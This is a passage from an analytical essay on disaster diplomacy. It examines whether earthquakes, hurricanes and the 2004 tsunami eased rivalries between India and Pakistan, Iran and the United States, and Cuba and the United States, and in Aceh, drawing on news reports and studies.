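In January 2001 an earthquake killed more than 15,000 people in the western Indian state of Gujarat. Musharraf sent relief supplies and telephoned the Indian prime minister, Atal Bihari Vajpayee. According to CBS News, Vajpayee had avoided speaking to him since the coup of October 1999 because he blamed Musharraf for that summer's border fighting. The call lasted six minutes. The Nautilus Institute's *SANDNet Weekly Update, February 6, 2001* (2001) records that Pakistan's military spokesman welcomed the call as a positive sign and that hundreds of Pakistanis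 applied for visas to visit relatives in the earthquake zone. India's foreign ministry said there was no plan for Musharraf to visit Gujarat.

The goodwill soured within days. A commentary from New Delhi, The Japan Times' *Musharraf blows chance to end impasse* (2001), complains that the Pakistani government told its own press that Vajpayee had made the call. If that is right, Musharraf's officials feared that making the first friendly gesture would look weak at home, whereas the proposed chain requires public pressure in favor of such gestures.

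Vajpayee nevertheless invited Musharraf to a summit in Agra that July. Zee News' *When General Pervez Musharraf Visited India for Historic Agra Summit* quotes Musharraf's memoir, in which he says his call "broke the ice" and led to the invitation. Ravishankar, writing for the Stimson Center, a research institute in Washington, also traces the summit to the earthquake. The Gujarat earthquake therefore came closer than most disasters to starting contact between leaders who had none. But both leaders also had reasons to meet that did not depend on public feeling. India had already made peace moves over Kashmir, which Musharraf criticised soon after the call, and a summit offered him the recognition that Vajpayee had withheld since the coup.

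Any improvement in relations that the earthquake contributed to lasted less than a year. The summit ended without an agreement. In December militants attacked India's parliament, and India blamed two groups based in Pakistan. By the end of the month, the presidents of the United States, Russia and France were trying to calm the two governments, as DW's *Alarmed World Leaders Call for Restraint over Kashmir* (2001) reports. In 2002 each country massed hundreds of thousands of troops near the Line of Control.

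### Aid across the Line of Control in 2005

Relations were much better when the next earthquake came. They had been warming since spring 2003, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *India-Pakistan*, and in April 2005 a bus service began to cross the Line of Control. On 4 October the two governments committed to reaching an agreement on withdrawing troops from the Siachen Glacier, a disputed high-mountain battlefield. Four days later a magnitude 7.6 earthquake killed more than 70,000 people in Pakistan, many of them in Pakistani-administered Kashmir, and over 1,300 on the Indian side.

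India offered help at once, and Pakistan accepted a first consignment of 25 tonnes of food, medicine, tents and blankets. On 26 October India announced $25 million in aid. The Lok Sabha's *Assistance to earthquake Victims* (2005), a government statement to India's lower house, puts the relief delivered by 23 November at about 1,300 tonnes.

Pakistan was far more cautious about Indian soldiers. The Independent reported that Pakistan ruled out joint rescue operations and turned down Indian helicopters, although it had urgently appealed for them. *Disaster diplomacy in Jammu and Kashmir* recounts that Pakistan would have accepted Indian military aircraft without their crews, but India insisted on using its own personnel. After one Indian cargo plane landed, the two sides could not agree on a second flight, so the next shipment went by train.

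A newspaper report cited by the Carnegie Endowment (2005) suggests that the rivalry still strongly shaped military habits. Officials linked to Pakistan's army said some units attended more to rebuilding defences against India than to rescuing trapped civilians. One military official said the government knew India would not attack but did not want to leave the line vulnerable. However, East Asia Forum's *Optimism to be had in Pakistan India relations* (2011) says that Indian soldiers crossed the line to help Pakistani troops and that India agreed to let Pakistani relief helicopters cross it.

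On 29 October bombs in Delhi killed at least 59 people, and India blamed Pakistani militants. Hours later the two governments agreed to open five crossings on the Line of Control for relief supplies and divided families. AsiaNews' *Kashmir, border opened* (2005) called the move unprecedented. Their decision to go ahead after such an attack is good evidence that the leaders were committed. There is much less evidence that public pressure made them act, and the two governments had already been in talks for more than two years.

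The crossings disappointed people in Kashmir. Muzamil Jaleel, writing for openDemocracy, described thousands of volunteers waiting to cross and help. But ReliefWeb's *AAI Pakistan sitrep 5 Nov 2005* (2005) reported that India had scaled back the first openings, apparently because of mined ground. On 7 November only one crossing opened, and only for supplies. According to Dawn, a Pakistani newspaper, police on the Pakistani side fired into the air and used tear gas on a crowd trying to get across. The Daily Star's *India, Pakistan trade aid at Kashmir border* (2005) reported that villagers there could already get aid by road and wanted to see their relatives. A week later, Dawn's *Fourth Kashmir crossing opens* (2005) reported that no civilians had yet crossed at any of the four points. AFP's *India and Pakistan open fifth Kashmir crossing* (2005) reported that the last crossing opened on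 16 November, again only for supplies.

Civilians did cross later that month. India's Ministry of External Affairs told parliament after the openings that 106 Indians and 11 Pakistanis had crossed by then. The agreement mattered a great deal to those 117 people and set a precedent on a line that had divided families for nearly 60 years, but it contributed little to the relief effort.

Pranab Mukherjee, India's defence minister, said that one earthquake "cannot alter the history of the last 50 years", as quoted in Chatham House's *India and Pakistan* (2005). *Disaster diplomacy in Jammu and Kashmir* later reached a similar conclusion, finding that the earthquake accelerated existing initiatives but did not create them, and that few of those that remain can be attributed to it. India and Pakistan never reached an agreement on the Siachen glacier. Altitude, weather and terrain caused about 97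 percent of the roughly 15,000 Indian casualties there, and even these losses among its own soldiers have not changed India's policy.

### Trust in foreigners near the fault line

The 2005 earthquake also produced unusually good evidence on whether relief changes attitudes. For *In Aid We Trust* (2010), Andrabi and Das surveyed 126 randomly chosen villages in four affected Pakistani districts, two of them in Kashmir, in 2009. Their census of more than 28,000 households asked which organisations had come to help. In a random tenth of these households, they asked a man and a woman to imagine dropping a 1,000-rupee note in the street and to say whether the person walking behind would return it if that person were a fellow villager, another Pakistani, a European or American, and so on.

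The study compared villages at different distances from the fault line. Comparing villages that received foreign aid with those that did not could have been misleading, because relief workers may have gone to places that already welcomed outsiders. Villages near the fault suffered more and received more foreign help, but before the earthquake they had resembled villages farther away in education and infrastructure.

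About 60 percent of people beside the fault trusted foreigners to return the note, compared with 45 percent at 20 kilometres and 30 percent at 40. With controls for other differences, trust in foreigners rose by 6 percentage points for every 10 kilometres closer to the fault, and trust in Europeans and Americans rose by 5. Trust in fellow villagers hardly varied with distance, which suggests that the earthquake had not made people more trusting in general. When Andrabi and Das accounted for how many households in a village reported foreign helpers, the effect of distance on trust in foreigners fell by about half.

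They found that in villages 10 kilometres nearer the fault, the share of households reporting foreign help was 8 points higher and trust in foreigners relative to locals was 6 points higher. From this, they estimate that trust would rise by 70 to 80 points if the share rose from none to all. The effects were still present more than three years after the relief workers left, much longer than goodwill after disasters usually seems to last.

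The study has limitations. Nobody had asked these villagers the same question before the earthquake, and a separate question about the kindness of foreigners gave no significant result. Andrabi and Das also could not rule out that villagers had learned how rich foreigners were, and so thought them less likely to keep the money. Andrabi and Das (2017) still attributed the difference to foreign aid and the presence of foreigners when they published the article in a journal.

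The result is encouraging for relief work, but it does not show that Pakistanis became friendlier to India, because the survey included no questions about Indians. Indian aid also came largely as goods handed to Pakistani officials, so it lacked people on the ground, which seems to have mattered most. The dispute over helicopter crews may have prevented the contact most likely to change minds.

People can also trust foreigners without supporting their governments. American aircraft flew more than 5,000 relief flights after the earthquake, yet a poll in June 2010 found that 68 percent of Pakistanis had an unfavourable view of the United States. The Center for Global Development, a research institute in Washington, distinguished trust in foreigners from trust in their policies when it discussed the study during Pakistan's 2010 floods. The mountain villagers were also a small part of the population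 and had little influence over the army's policy on Kashmir. Finally, the study measured what victims thought of their helpers, whereas the proposed chain mostly concerns what people in the other country think of the victims.

### Does communal violence explain the difference?

Akcinaroglu and her colleagues think that communal violence keeps public sympathy from becoming pressure on leaders. Radziszewski and DiCicco argue that regular violence between Hindus and Muslims keeps people afraid of the enemy, so even leaders who want peace find the rivalry hard to change. This is plausible, but hard to establish from two pairs of countries that differ in so many other ways.

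| Possible explanation | Greece and Turkey, 1999 | India and Pakistan, 2001 and 2005 |
|---|---|---|
| Communal violence | Little | Recurrent between Hindus and Muslims |
| Who needed help | Both countries within three weeks | Mainly one country each time |
| Reward from outside | EU candidacy for Turkey | Nothing comparable |
| Concession at stake | A veto in Brussels | Troops and territory in Kashmir |
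| Militant attacks during the thaw | No major attack blamed on the rival | Attacks in Delhi in both years |

Any one of these differences could explain the contrast, and two cases are too few to separate five explanations. Causation may also run the other way, since the quarrel with Pakistan gives Indian politicians a reason to treat Muslims as suspect. A proper test would need many pairs of rivals, with communal violence measured before each disaster.

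Comparing relations between India and Pakistan after the 2001 and 2005 earthquakes helps a little, because most of the differences in the table do not apply. If communal violence decided the outcome, cooperation should have been harder in 2005, because riots in Gujarat in early 2002 had killed more than a thousand people, most of them Muslims. Instead, the governments agreed on the crossings just after a bombing, whereas the earlier thaw had ended in a military standoff. The state of the talks had clearly improved between the two earthquakes. The pandemic of 2020 does not help to settle the matter, because Radziszewski and DiCicco judge that neither India's prime minister, Narendra Modi, nor Pakistan's, Imran Khan, seemed genuinely interested in peace. Hostile leaders could have prevented a thaw even without hostile publics.

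Akcinaroglu and her colleagues have still identified something important about violence in general. The much larger study *Disasters and the Dynamics of Interstate Rivalry* links disasters to more conflict between rivals, which is also a reason to doubt that sympathy usually prevails.

### From Mumbai to the fighting of May 2025

The peace process that the 2005 earthquake had helped advance lasted about three more years. In November 2008 gunmen attacked Mumbai, and India suspended the talks after blaming Lashkar-e-Taiba, a militant group based in Pakistan. In September 2014 floods killed hundreds of people in both countries, but Ravishankar notes that the two governments did not cooperate on relief. An attack on Indian forces at Pulwama in Kashmir led to another armed confrontation in 2019. The two countries later had a further armed confrontation, despite the outpouring of sympathy in 2021.

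On 22 April 2025 gunmen killed 26 people, most of them tourists, near Pahalgam in Indian-held Kashmir. Charaniya was then running a survey in India on territorial disputes, reported in *War and Peace* (2025), and interviews were under way in Delhi. The main experiment had 2,513 respondents in four states. Those who learned of India's peaceful 2015 border settlement with Bangladesh became modestly more supportive of settling other disputes, but no less willing to use force. Charaniya repeated the experiment in Delhi immediately after the attack, which allowed a comparison of 1,113 people interviewed before and after it.

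After the attack, support for settlement and compromise fell sharply, even in disputes with neighbours that had nothing to do with it, and support for military action rose. The comparison measures only the initial reaction, not how long the anger lasted. Still, it suggests that news of violence affects Indian opinion much more than news of cooperation does, so an earthquake would have to produce a great deal of sympathy to offset one such attack.

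India blamed Pakistan, expelled Pakistani diplomats and suspended the 1960 Indus Waters Treaty, which governed the rivers the two countries share. Pakistan responded by suspending the 1972 agreement that established the Line of Control. The essay *Diplomacy Deferred Is Stability Denied* argues that gestures such as suspending the water treaty often serve to show resolve to voters at home. On 7 May India struck Pakistan in Operation Sindoor, and the two militaries fought until a ceasefire on 10 May.

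Online discussion of the crisis often treated it as a religious conflict. *Longitudinal Multi-Dimensional Analysis of India-Pakistan Conflict Discourse on Reddit (2019-2025)* (2026) used a language model to classify 2,013 comments that framed the crisis in religious or cultural terms. The model rated 79.3 percent of those in Indian communities as negative, compared with 63.6 percent in the main Pakistani one. Reddit users are not typical of either country, and only about 235 of the comments came from the Pakistani side. But the results are consistent with the idea that communal hostility and the rivalry between the states reinforce each other.

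The ceasefire did not restore the treaty, whose provisions for exchanging river data and flood warnings had survived the wars of 1965, 1971 and 1999. The crisis of 2025 therefore also damaged one of the oldest forms of disaster cooperation between the two countries.

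## Aid between enemies and why goodwill fades

In 2005 Pakistan accepted Indian tents but not Indian helicopter crews, although it badly needed helicopters. Governments make such distinctions because aid from an enemy also suggests that the giver wants a better relationship. The recipient has to judge whether the offer is sincere and what it would lose by accepting.

The hopeful view of such signals goes back to the psychologist Charles Osgood, who proposed winding down the Cold War through a series of concessions. One side makes a small concession and makes clear that it expects one in return. If the adversary responds, each further step can be larger than the last. *Disaster, Disease, and Environmental Degradation* (LeoGrande and Jiménez 2022), a history of cooperation between Cuba and the United States, treats disaster diplomacy as a related idea. An offer of aid is an obvious first step,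 since it is a small concession and few voters object to helping victims.

### What an offer of aid reveals

An offer of aid is easy to make, so it is weak evidence of what the giver will do next. A government with no interest in rapprochement can still gain from offering, because it looks generous abroad, appeals directly to the other country's people, and makes their rulers look callous if they refuse.

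Accepting aid from an enemy is riskier than offering it. It amounts to admitting that the state cannot look after its own people, and it may let foreign soldiers or officials into the disaster zone. A government under sanctions also weakens its complaint against them if it accepts food from the country that imposed them. So refusing can be rational for a government, even though the victims suffer for it. A government may also refuse because it does not need the help, though one that refuses out of pride will give the same reason. In an interview with the Council on Foreign Relations after Hurricane Katrina, the aid specialist Laurence Simon pointed out that disaster zones fill up with people and things nobody needs, and that Sri Lanka turned away foreign medical staff after the 2004 tsunami because it had enough of its own.

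Some invented numbers show how little an offer of aid should change a sceptical government's mind. Suppose it thinks there is a 20 percent chance that its rival wants rapprochement. A rival that does would offer aid after an earthquake 90 percent of the time, and one that doesn't would still offer it 70 percent of the time to protect its reputation. An offer then raises the estimate only to about 24 percent, while silence lowers it to about 8 percent. If the rival instead permanently lifted its sanctions, which a friendly government would do 30 percent of the time and a hostile one 2 percent, the estimate would rise to 79 percent. Osgood's scheme therefore has a difficulty at the start, because a rival may not believe a first step that carries little risk.

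### Iran and the United States after Bam

An earthquake on 26 December 2003 destroyed much of the Iranian city of Bam and killed more than 30,000 people. The United States and Iran had not had diplomatic relations since the hostage crisis that began in 1979, and President George W. Bush had placed Iran in an "axis of evil". The US government nevertheless sent doctors, relief workers and about a dozen planeloads of supplies, and Iran accepted the help. Dawn's *US, Iran far away from detente* (2004) reports warm words from both reformists and conservatives in Tehran.

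The United States also eased its policy slightly. On 31 December, the White House's *Statement by the Deputy Press Secretary* (2003) announced a licence that let Americans send money to organisations doing relief work in Iran. The licence was to last 90 days, according to The Daily Star's *US eases sanctions on Iran for quake aid* (2004). Previously, each payment had required its own permit, often after a long wait. TerraDaily reported that Secretary of State Colin Powell had campaigned for the change. In Arab News' *Tehran Sees Change in US Stance* (2004), the former Iranian president Ali Akbar Hashemi Rafsanjani called it one of several positive signals from Washington over the preceding months.

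Washington then proposed a visit by Senator Elizabeth Dole, a former head of the American Red Cross, perhaps accompanied by a member of the Bush family. The Associated Press (2004) reported that such a trip would signal interest in a political opening, and that Iranian hardliners were already accusing the United States of meddling. Dawn's *Iran rejects US plea to let in aid mission* records that Iran asked to hold the visit "in abeyance". Washington dropped the idea on 2 January, ending the most promising part of the opening after a week.

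The Tehran daily *Kayhan*, quoted in the American socialist newspaper *The Militant*, wanted "something more substantial" first. It listed a permanent end to sanctions, the return of Iranian assets frozen since 1979 and a retraction of the "axis of evil" label. *Kayhan* was asking for a politically difficult signal instead of an easy one, but its demands were far more than any American president was likely to concede because of an earthquake. Iran's caution about the visit is easier to defend. Pictures of the president's relatives among the ruins would have helped Bush at once, while the Iranian officials who welcomed them would have had to answer to the hardliners without any American concession to point to.

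When another earthquake struck southern Iran in February 2005, Iran said it could cope and declined American aid but accepted help from several other countries. Later that year, the United States at first did not respond to Iran's offer of aid after Hurricane Katrina. In *The failure of disaster diplomacy*, Kelman and Gaillard link Iran's refusal to memories of the Dole affair. If they are right, the attempt to turn relief into diplomacy made it harder for Iran to accept the next offer of aid.

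In February 2026 the United States and Israel attacked Iran. According to Arms Control Association's *Trump Casts Doubt on Iran Talks* (2026), a June memorandum ended the war, but in December Ravid (2026), in *Scoop*, still describes efforts to end it. No direct talks are planned. Iran wants the Americans to lift sanctions and end a naval blockade before any meeting, and American officials refuse to make concessions to get one. Nearly 23 years after the *Kayhan* editorial, the two governments still disagree about who should make the first major concession.

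### Cuba and the United States after Katrina

After Hurricane Katrina flooded New Orleans in 2005, Cuba, a poor country under American embargo, offered help to the United States. Its leader, Fidel Castro, proposed sending 1,100 doctors, later raised to 1,586, and at least 26 tons of supplies. *Castro and Chavez's offers of help* (Newman) reported Castro's complaint that there had been "absolutely no response". *Bush Administration Refuses Cuban Offer of Medical Assistance Following Katrina* (Gershman and Zunes, 2005) dates the formal offer to 2 September, when New Orleans was desperately short of medical staff. Washington declined the doctors as unnecessary and did not change its policy toward Cuba. Castro had risked very little, because Bush would either have to let Cuban doctors save American lives on television or seem to put politics before patients. The offer may still have been sincere,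 since Cuba already had doctors working in other poor countries.

When Hurricane Wilma struck Cuba in October, it was the United States that offered help this time. Castro agreed to let American specialists assess the damage, on condition that they also discuss regional cooperation on disasters. He wanted Cuba to be a partner rather than a country begging for help. The State Department called the Cuban proposal a "political show" and withdrew the team, ending the exchange that had begun with Katrina.

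Both governments had a better chance to cooperate in 2008, when five storms did about $5 billion of damage to Cuba and Washington raised its aid offer from $100,000 to $6.3 million. It offered $5 million of this directly to the Cuban government without conditions, which it had never done before. Cuba refused and asked for a six-month suspension of the embargo so that it could buy building materials, but Bush refused. LeoGrande and Jiménez attribute Cuba's decision partly to pride. But the money would have covered only about 0.13 percent of the damage, so Cuba gave up little for even a slim chance of suspending the embargo, which mattered much more.

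More recent hurricanes do not seem to have changed the relationship. In late January 2026, three months after Hurricane Melissa struck eastern Cuba, President Donald Trump imposed an oil embargo that led to long blackouts and fuel rationing. In May Secretary of State Marco Rubio announced $100 million in aid. *Cuba* (Montgomery 2026), an article highly critical of American policy, describes the first flight in July, which carried food and soap for 700 families in packages with American flag stickers. To keep the aid out of official hands, the State Department assigned a Catholic charity $60 million, enough to supply more than 500,000 of Cuba's 9 million people with kits that each last barely ten days. Rubio also used the aid against Cuba's government, telling Cubans in a video that a new relationship had to be with them directly because their rulers had plundered the country.

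Cuba accepted the US offer of aid in 2026, though it had refused one in 2008, when relations were less hostile and the United States offered money to the government itself. The most likely reason for the difference is that Cuba's need was greater in 2026. Measuring goodwill by counting accepted offers would therefore suggest that relations had improved between 2008 and 2026, although they had clearly deteriorated.

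By the end of June the two governments' talks were at a standstill, as Andrea Rodríguez (2026) reported in *Cuban official says talks with the US are at a standstill*, and Washington had put sanctions on Cuba's president. In The Jerusalem Post's *Cuba denies formal US negotiations as Donald Trump tightens pressure on Havana*, Cuba's top diplomat in Washington says that the two sides are in contact but have not begun formal negotiations. The Cuban embassy said on 21 November that its offer of dialogue "remains on the table", according to Dominguez (2026), in *Cuban Leadership Reiterates Willingness for Dialogue with U.S.*

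### Food for North Korea

North Korea has received food aid on and off since 1995, when a series of floods, droughts and famines began. Some estimates put the deaths at more than a million. Kelman and Gaillard mainly blame the state's mismanagement of farming, which turned bad weather into hunger. They write that North Korea repeatedly promised military concessions or better access for outsiders, received some food, and then broke its promise, after which the aid stopped. A huge train explosion in April 2004 also brought foreign aid, but the country closed itself off again soon afterwards.

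In the last of these bargains, made in February 2012, North Korea was to receive American food in exchange for progress on curbing its nuclear weapons and missiles. A month later Washington stopped the aid because North Korea had announced a missile test, though it had not yet carried it out. The planned test angered even China, North Korea's main ally.

In this case, the United States offered food more in exchange for limits on weapons than as a signal of goodwill. Such an exchange can work between parties that distrust each other if each can check what it is getting and loses something by cheating. But North Korea's rulers evidently valued the launch more than the food, perhaps because the people who would go hungry could not remove them from power. Tying food to weapons gave diplomats something to trade, but it also made it hard for the United States to continue feeding people after a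 launch.

Donald Trump and North Korean leader Kim Jong Un met in 2018 and 2019 without a disaster prompting them to. Their last meeting was on 30 June 2019, as O'Connor (2026) notes in *Why Trump should still talk to North Korea*. In November 2026, Kim ignored an offer to meet Trump during Trump's visit to Asia. Days later, he toured plants that make nuclear material and called for more weapons, according to PBS News' *North Korea's Kim vows to build more nuclear weapons* (2026).

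### Kelman's reasons for failure

Kelman thinks dealing with disasters ranks low among leaders' aims. Reconciliation may not be an aim at all, or it may matter less than holding on to power. In E-International Relations, he gives the example of Ethiopia and Eritrea, which would not link drought relief to settling their conflict between 1998 and 2000. Leaders also use aid as a weapon, as Castro and Rubio arguably did, and old grievances return once the emergency has passed. If a government denies needing help, there is no occasion for talks. Kelman and colleagues add that another crisis can push efforts at reconciliation aside.

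The disasters were also unrelated to most of what these rivals disputed. The earthquake in Bam did not change either government's position on sanctions or frozen assets, and Katrina was irrelevant to how Cuba should be governed. North Korea is a partial exception because its negotiators could use the famine to seek concessions, but the famine gave the regime no reason to think it needed fewer weapons.

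Almost every pair of rivals has grievances and distrust, including Greece and Turkey in 1999, so neither can explain why one disaster helped and another did not. The priority that leaders give to reconciliation is a more useful explanation because it varies much more from case to case. LeoGrande and Jiménez reach a similar view of Osgood's scheme. The Cold War superpowers both urgently wanted to avoid nuclear war, which made small mutual steps worth the risk. Cuba and the United States had no comparable shared aim, and in the half-century to 2011 that the essay covers, they never both wanted normal relations on terms the other could accept.

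### Goodwill that faded and goodwill never tested

Showing that goodwill faded requires evidence that attitudes warmed after the disaster and cooled later. There is no evidence of either between the US and Cuban governments after Hurricane Katrina, because Washington never accepted Cuba's offer of 1,586 doctors. Nobody knows whether having those doctors in Louisiana would have changed anything.

The Bam earthquake is a closer example of fading goodwill, with kind words in January 2004 and a refusal in February 2005. But the kind words may have been only courtesy, and Iran turned down the one meeting that could have shown whether they meant more. In the North Korean case, the parties repeatedly tested each other's promises, and the promises failed.

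Among ordinary people, goodwill may not fade so fast. The Pakistani villagers' trust in foreigners outlasted the relief effort by years, though they had little influence on their government. If goodwill fades, the remedy is an early agreement that will outlast it, but if goodwill is only untested, somebody has to accept an offer that may be a trick.

### What makes an effect last

Hurricane Michelle did have a lasting effect on relations between Cuba and the United States. It caused $2.8 billion of damage to Cuba in November 2001, and Washington offered condolences, an assessment team and possible aid through private organisations. Cuba's foreign minister declined the "kindly offered" help and asked instead to make a one-time purchase of American food to replace what the storm had destroyed. The embargo already exempted food, so diplomats agreed on terms quickly. Cuba kept buying, and by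 2010 it was spending more than $300 million a year.

The trade continued despite insults in 2004, the quarrel over Wilma and the failed offers of 2008. It had several advantages over relief. Cuba was a paying customer, so it admitted no weakness, and the existing exemption spared Bush a fight over the law. Most importantly, Cubans needed food and American suppliers wanted sales every year, so both sides had an interest in continuing long after the storm damage no longer mattered.

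Institutions and repeated contact also help, because they give officials a reason to meet after sympathy fades. Regular meetings and dozens of agreements helped sustain a decade of better relations between Greece and Turkey, and the lasting settlement in Aceh rests on a signed agreement. An institution still needs a purpose its members value, or it may achieve as little as the joint Greek–Turkish disaster unit did.

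### Why hurricane scientists kept talking

The United States and Cuba began working together to track hurricanes in the early twentieth century and continued even during the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962. Cuba barred American weather planes from its airspace after the failed American-backed invasion at the Bay of Pigs, but let them return when Hurricane Inez approached in 1966. Meteorologists from both countries met at training courses in Florida and became friends. Each country needed the other's data every season because a storm that crosses Cuba may reach Florida next.

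LeoGrande and Jiménez offer a better explanation than Kelman of why this work flourished. They argue that it involved a few professionals, helped both countries and attracted little attention, so it did politicians almost no harm. Kelman suggests that it flourished most likely because the two governments were unaware of it, but that cannot be the whole explanation, since officials on both sides had to approve parts of it. For years the State Department and the US Air Force kept military weather planes away from Cuba. They relented in 2003, only after the director of the National Hurricane Center persuaded the department.

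Local officials can use the same freedom, since a mayor can learn about evacuation without taking a position on the embargo. Keyser and Smith (2009) describe a visit to Cuba led by the mayor of Galveston, a hurricane-prone city in Texas, to compare storm preparations.

Cooperation became harder when it was more visible. After the Haitian earthquake of January 2010, Cuba let American planes carrying the injured cross its airspace, and diplomats planned a hospital in Haiti that the United States would build and Cubans would staff. Cuba then asked the United States to suspend its programme encouraging Cuban medical workers abroad to defect. The United States refused, Cuba asked for two hospitals instead of one, and the talks collapsed. The director of an American lobby group had also attacked any use of the earthquake "as a springboard for bilateral relations".

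Opponents of reconciliation thus believe in disaster diplomacy too, and they try to stop small forms of cooperation because they expect larger ones to follow. American officials avoided this opposition after an oil rig exploded in the Gulf of Mexico in April 2010. They worried about a similar accident in Cuban waters but did not want to be seen negotiating with Cuba, so they dealt mainly with Repsol, the Spanish company planning to drill there. Repsol promised to meet American safety standards and admit American inspectors. Such arrangements reduce danger, but because the cooperation is kept out of sight, it changes few voters' minds about the enemy and has limited influence on the wider relationship.

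### Whether researchers set the bar too high

A sympathetic critic could object that it is unfair to expect an earthquake to end a rivalry, since no single summit or trade deal does so either. The objection has some force against Kelman and Gaillard, who write that every case examined in detail has failed, yet in the same article credit the tsunami with helping the Aceh peace process succeed. Both statements can be true only if success means that disaster work alone created a new and lasting peace. That test is fair for the claim that disasters start reconciliations, but too strict for the claim that they act as catalysts. Kelman himself calls it naive to expect one tornado to overcome centuries of differences.

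Small steps may also prepare for a later change, though their effect is hard to trace. In December 2014, Presidents Barack Obama and Raúl Castro announced that they would restore diplomatic relations. No hurricane prompted the decision, which followed secret talks in which prisoners were a central subject. Decades of practical contact may have made the decision easier, but it depended on two leaders who wanted it, and President Donald Trump later reversed much of the policy.

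A fairer test is whether a disaster made the next modest step more likely. Researchers could decide in advance to look for a temporary easing made permanent, a meeting between officials with authority to negotiate, or acceptance of the next offer of help. Hurricane Michelle passes because a single purchase became regular trade. Bam fails even this test because Iran declined the proposed visit within days and the next American offer within 14 months. Katrina also fails. This lower standard somewhat improves the record of disaster diplomacy, but the three cases in which hopes of a breakthrough were highest still fail.

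## Changing the bargain in a civil war in Aceh and Sri Lanka

The Indian Ocean tsunami of 26 December 2004 struck two places with long separatist conflicts, Aceh, at the northern tip of Sumatra, and the north and east of Sri Lanka. Eight months later, the Indonesian government and the Free Aceh Movement (GAM) signed a peace agreement. The Sri Lankan government and the Liberation Tigers of Tamil Eelam (Tamil Tigers) let a ceasefire collapse and went back to war. Because both conflicts were over who should govern part of a country, the lessons for rival states may lie mainly in the reasoning about when a settlement becomes better than more fighting.

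Aceh and Sri Lanka make an unusually good comparison because the same tsunami struck both, and both had foreign mediators and received large amounts of aid. Stokke, Törnquist and Sindre point out in *Conflict Resolution and Democratisation in the Aftermath of the 2004 Tsunami* that a disaster common to both places cannot by itself explain why Aceh made peace and Sri Lanka did not. The explanation must lie in how the disaster affected two different conflicts.

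### Aceh before the tsunami

GAM declared Aceh independent in 1976. Estimates of deaths in the war that followed range from just over 9,000 to almost 15,000. In December 2002 GAM and the Indonesian government signed a truce, but GAM would not give up its demand for independence and the army began to undermine the agreement, according to a study by Edward Aspinall and Harold Crouch quoted on the website Tamil Nation. The truce collapsed after five months. On 19 May 2003 the government imposed martial law and closed the province to almost all outsiders. It sent 40,000 soldiers and 12,000 police, according to Climate Diplomacy's *The Indian Ocean Tsunami of 2004 in Aceh, Indonesia*. The offensive killed more than 2,000 people and drove 125,000 from their homes.

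The army's offensive also badly weakened GAM. International Crisis Group's briefing *Aceh* (2005) reports that by mid-2004 GAM had lost most of its strength in the towns. Its commanders told local units to retreat to larger bases and to attack only with permission. In September the army killed Ishak Daud, who led the only region still fighting at its earlier strength. *Armed Separatism and the 2004 Tsunami in Aceh* (Waizenegger 2007) estimates that GAM lost up to a quarter of its fighters in the two years before the tsunami, while Climate Diplomacy puts the loss at nearly half of its military capacity. On either estimate GAM could go on fighting, but several of its commanders wanted a way out.

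Indonesia's leadership changed in the same months. Susilo Bambang Yudhoyono, a retired general, won the presidency in 2004 after promising a negotiated peace in Aceh. His vice-president, Jusuf Kalla, had broad support in Golkar, the party of the former dictator Suharto. The two men could therefore offer concessions with less fear of the army and parliament than their predecessors had.

Kalla had been looking for contacts with GAM since early 2004. In February his deputy, Farid Husein, flew to Finland to see Juha Christensen, a businessman who knew GAM's exiled leaders in Sweden. Christensen brought in Martti Ahtisaari, the former Finnish president. Other go-betweens reached GAM's commander in Aceh, Muzakkir Manaf. One reported that Muzakkir had three conditions: GAM must not lose face, the army must not pursue its fighters, and its members must not go to prison.

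On 31 October 2004, Kalla's envoys and two little-known GAM members signed a nine-point agreement in Kuala Lumpur that was essentially an offer to buy the rebels out. Each GAM leader would get 20 hectares of plantation land, and each fighter who handed in a gun would get five. The agreement also included a compensation fund of about $6 million, free electricity for mosques, and two Boeing 737s for the provincial government. But it offered GAM no new political role, and it collapsed when the news leaked. Field commanders asked whether Muzakkir had taken a bribe. On 4 December the exiles in Sweden, whom nobody had consulted, warned all commanders not to let Jakarta make fools of them.

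Kalla's team then tried to reach the exiles. Waizenegger writes that four days before the tsunami, after both sides had agreed to further talks, Kalla and Christensen invited Ahtisaari to mediate. Humanitarian Practice Network's *Disaster diplomacy in Aceh*, by Kelman and Gaillard, dates the start of secret talks to 24 December. By either account, the tsunami did not start the diplomacy. But there was little to build on, since the one deal already signed had failed and the exiles had not yet given up their demand for independence.

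### What the tsunami changed in Aceh

The tsunami killed between 130,000 and 170,000 people in Aceh, at least ten times as many as the war had killed in nearly three decades. It hit the government's forces harder than the rebels, because the army had its posts and housing on the coast while GAM was mostly in the hills. Official figures list 2,698 soldiers and police as dead or missing. GAM's spokesman, Irwandi Yusuf, said the group had lost only 70 fighters, and about 100 more members reportedly drowned in flooded prisons.

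The tsunami did more immediate damage to the army but probably more lasting damage to GAM. Jakarta could replace its losses and soon sent 6,173 more troops, whereas the wave had destroyed coastal towns that GAM relied on for supplies. Peter Felstead, editor of *Jane's Defence Weekly*, told VOA that a group like GAM might need years to rebuild its strength.

The tsunami did not immediately stop the fighting in Aceh. GAM declared a ceasefire on 27 December, but the army kept up its raids and in January announced that it had killed 208 rebels since the tsunami. Earlier in the offensive it had been killing about 115 a month. GAM replied that most of the dead were unarmed civilians. Kelman and Gaillard write that the guns quickly fell silent, but this is wrong for the first weeks, when the war intensified.

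The arrival of foreigners changed the situation much more. Within ten days, several hundred journalists were working in a province that had been closed for a year and a half. During 2005, 124 international and 430 Indonesian aid organisations operated there. Their presence made open abuses riskier for both sides, but only where there were witnesses. The army stepped up its operations in East Aceh, away from the worst damage on the northern and western coasts.

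Foreign donors pledged $8.8 billion, more than the estimated $7 billion cost of rebuilding. The money was meant for survivors rather than rebels, but it also gave influential people a reason to want peace. Companies linked to GAM could operate more freely, and many senior members found well-paid jobs in reconstruction. International Crisis Group's *Aceh is Building Peace from its Ruins* (2005) reports that donors made clear that continued fighting would hinder relief.

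The distribution of aid could also have caused new resentment. *Two Solitudes*, based on interviews in Aceh in 2006 and 2007, found that tsunami survivors received far more help than victims of the war. An Acehnese anti-corruption group estimated that corruption had affected 30 to 40 percent of all aid funds.

Finally, the tsunami gave both sides a way to compromise without seeming to surrender. GAM could say it was giving up independence for the sake of the survivors, which met Muzakkir's first condition better than a plantation and a cash payment had. Many Acehnese saw the tsunami as a lesson or judgment from God, which strengthened the moral case for peace. Yudhoyono had to answer critics who saw no benefit in talking to GAM again, but he later said he had worried more about "the judgment of history" if he missed the chance.

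### The Helsinki agreement

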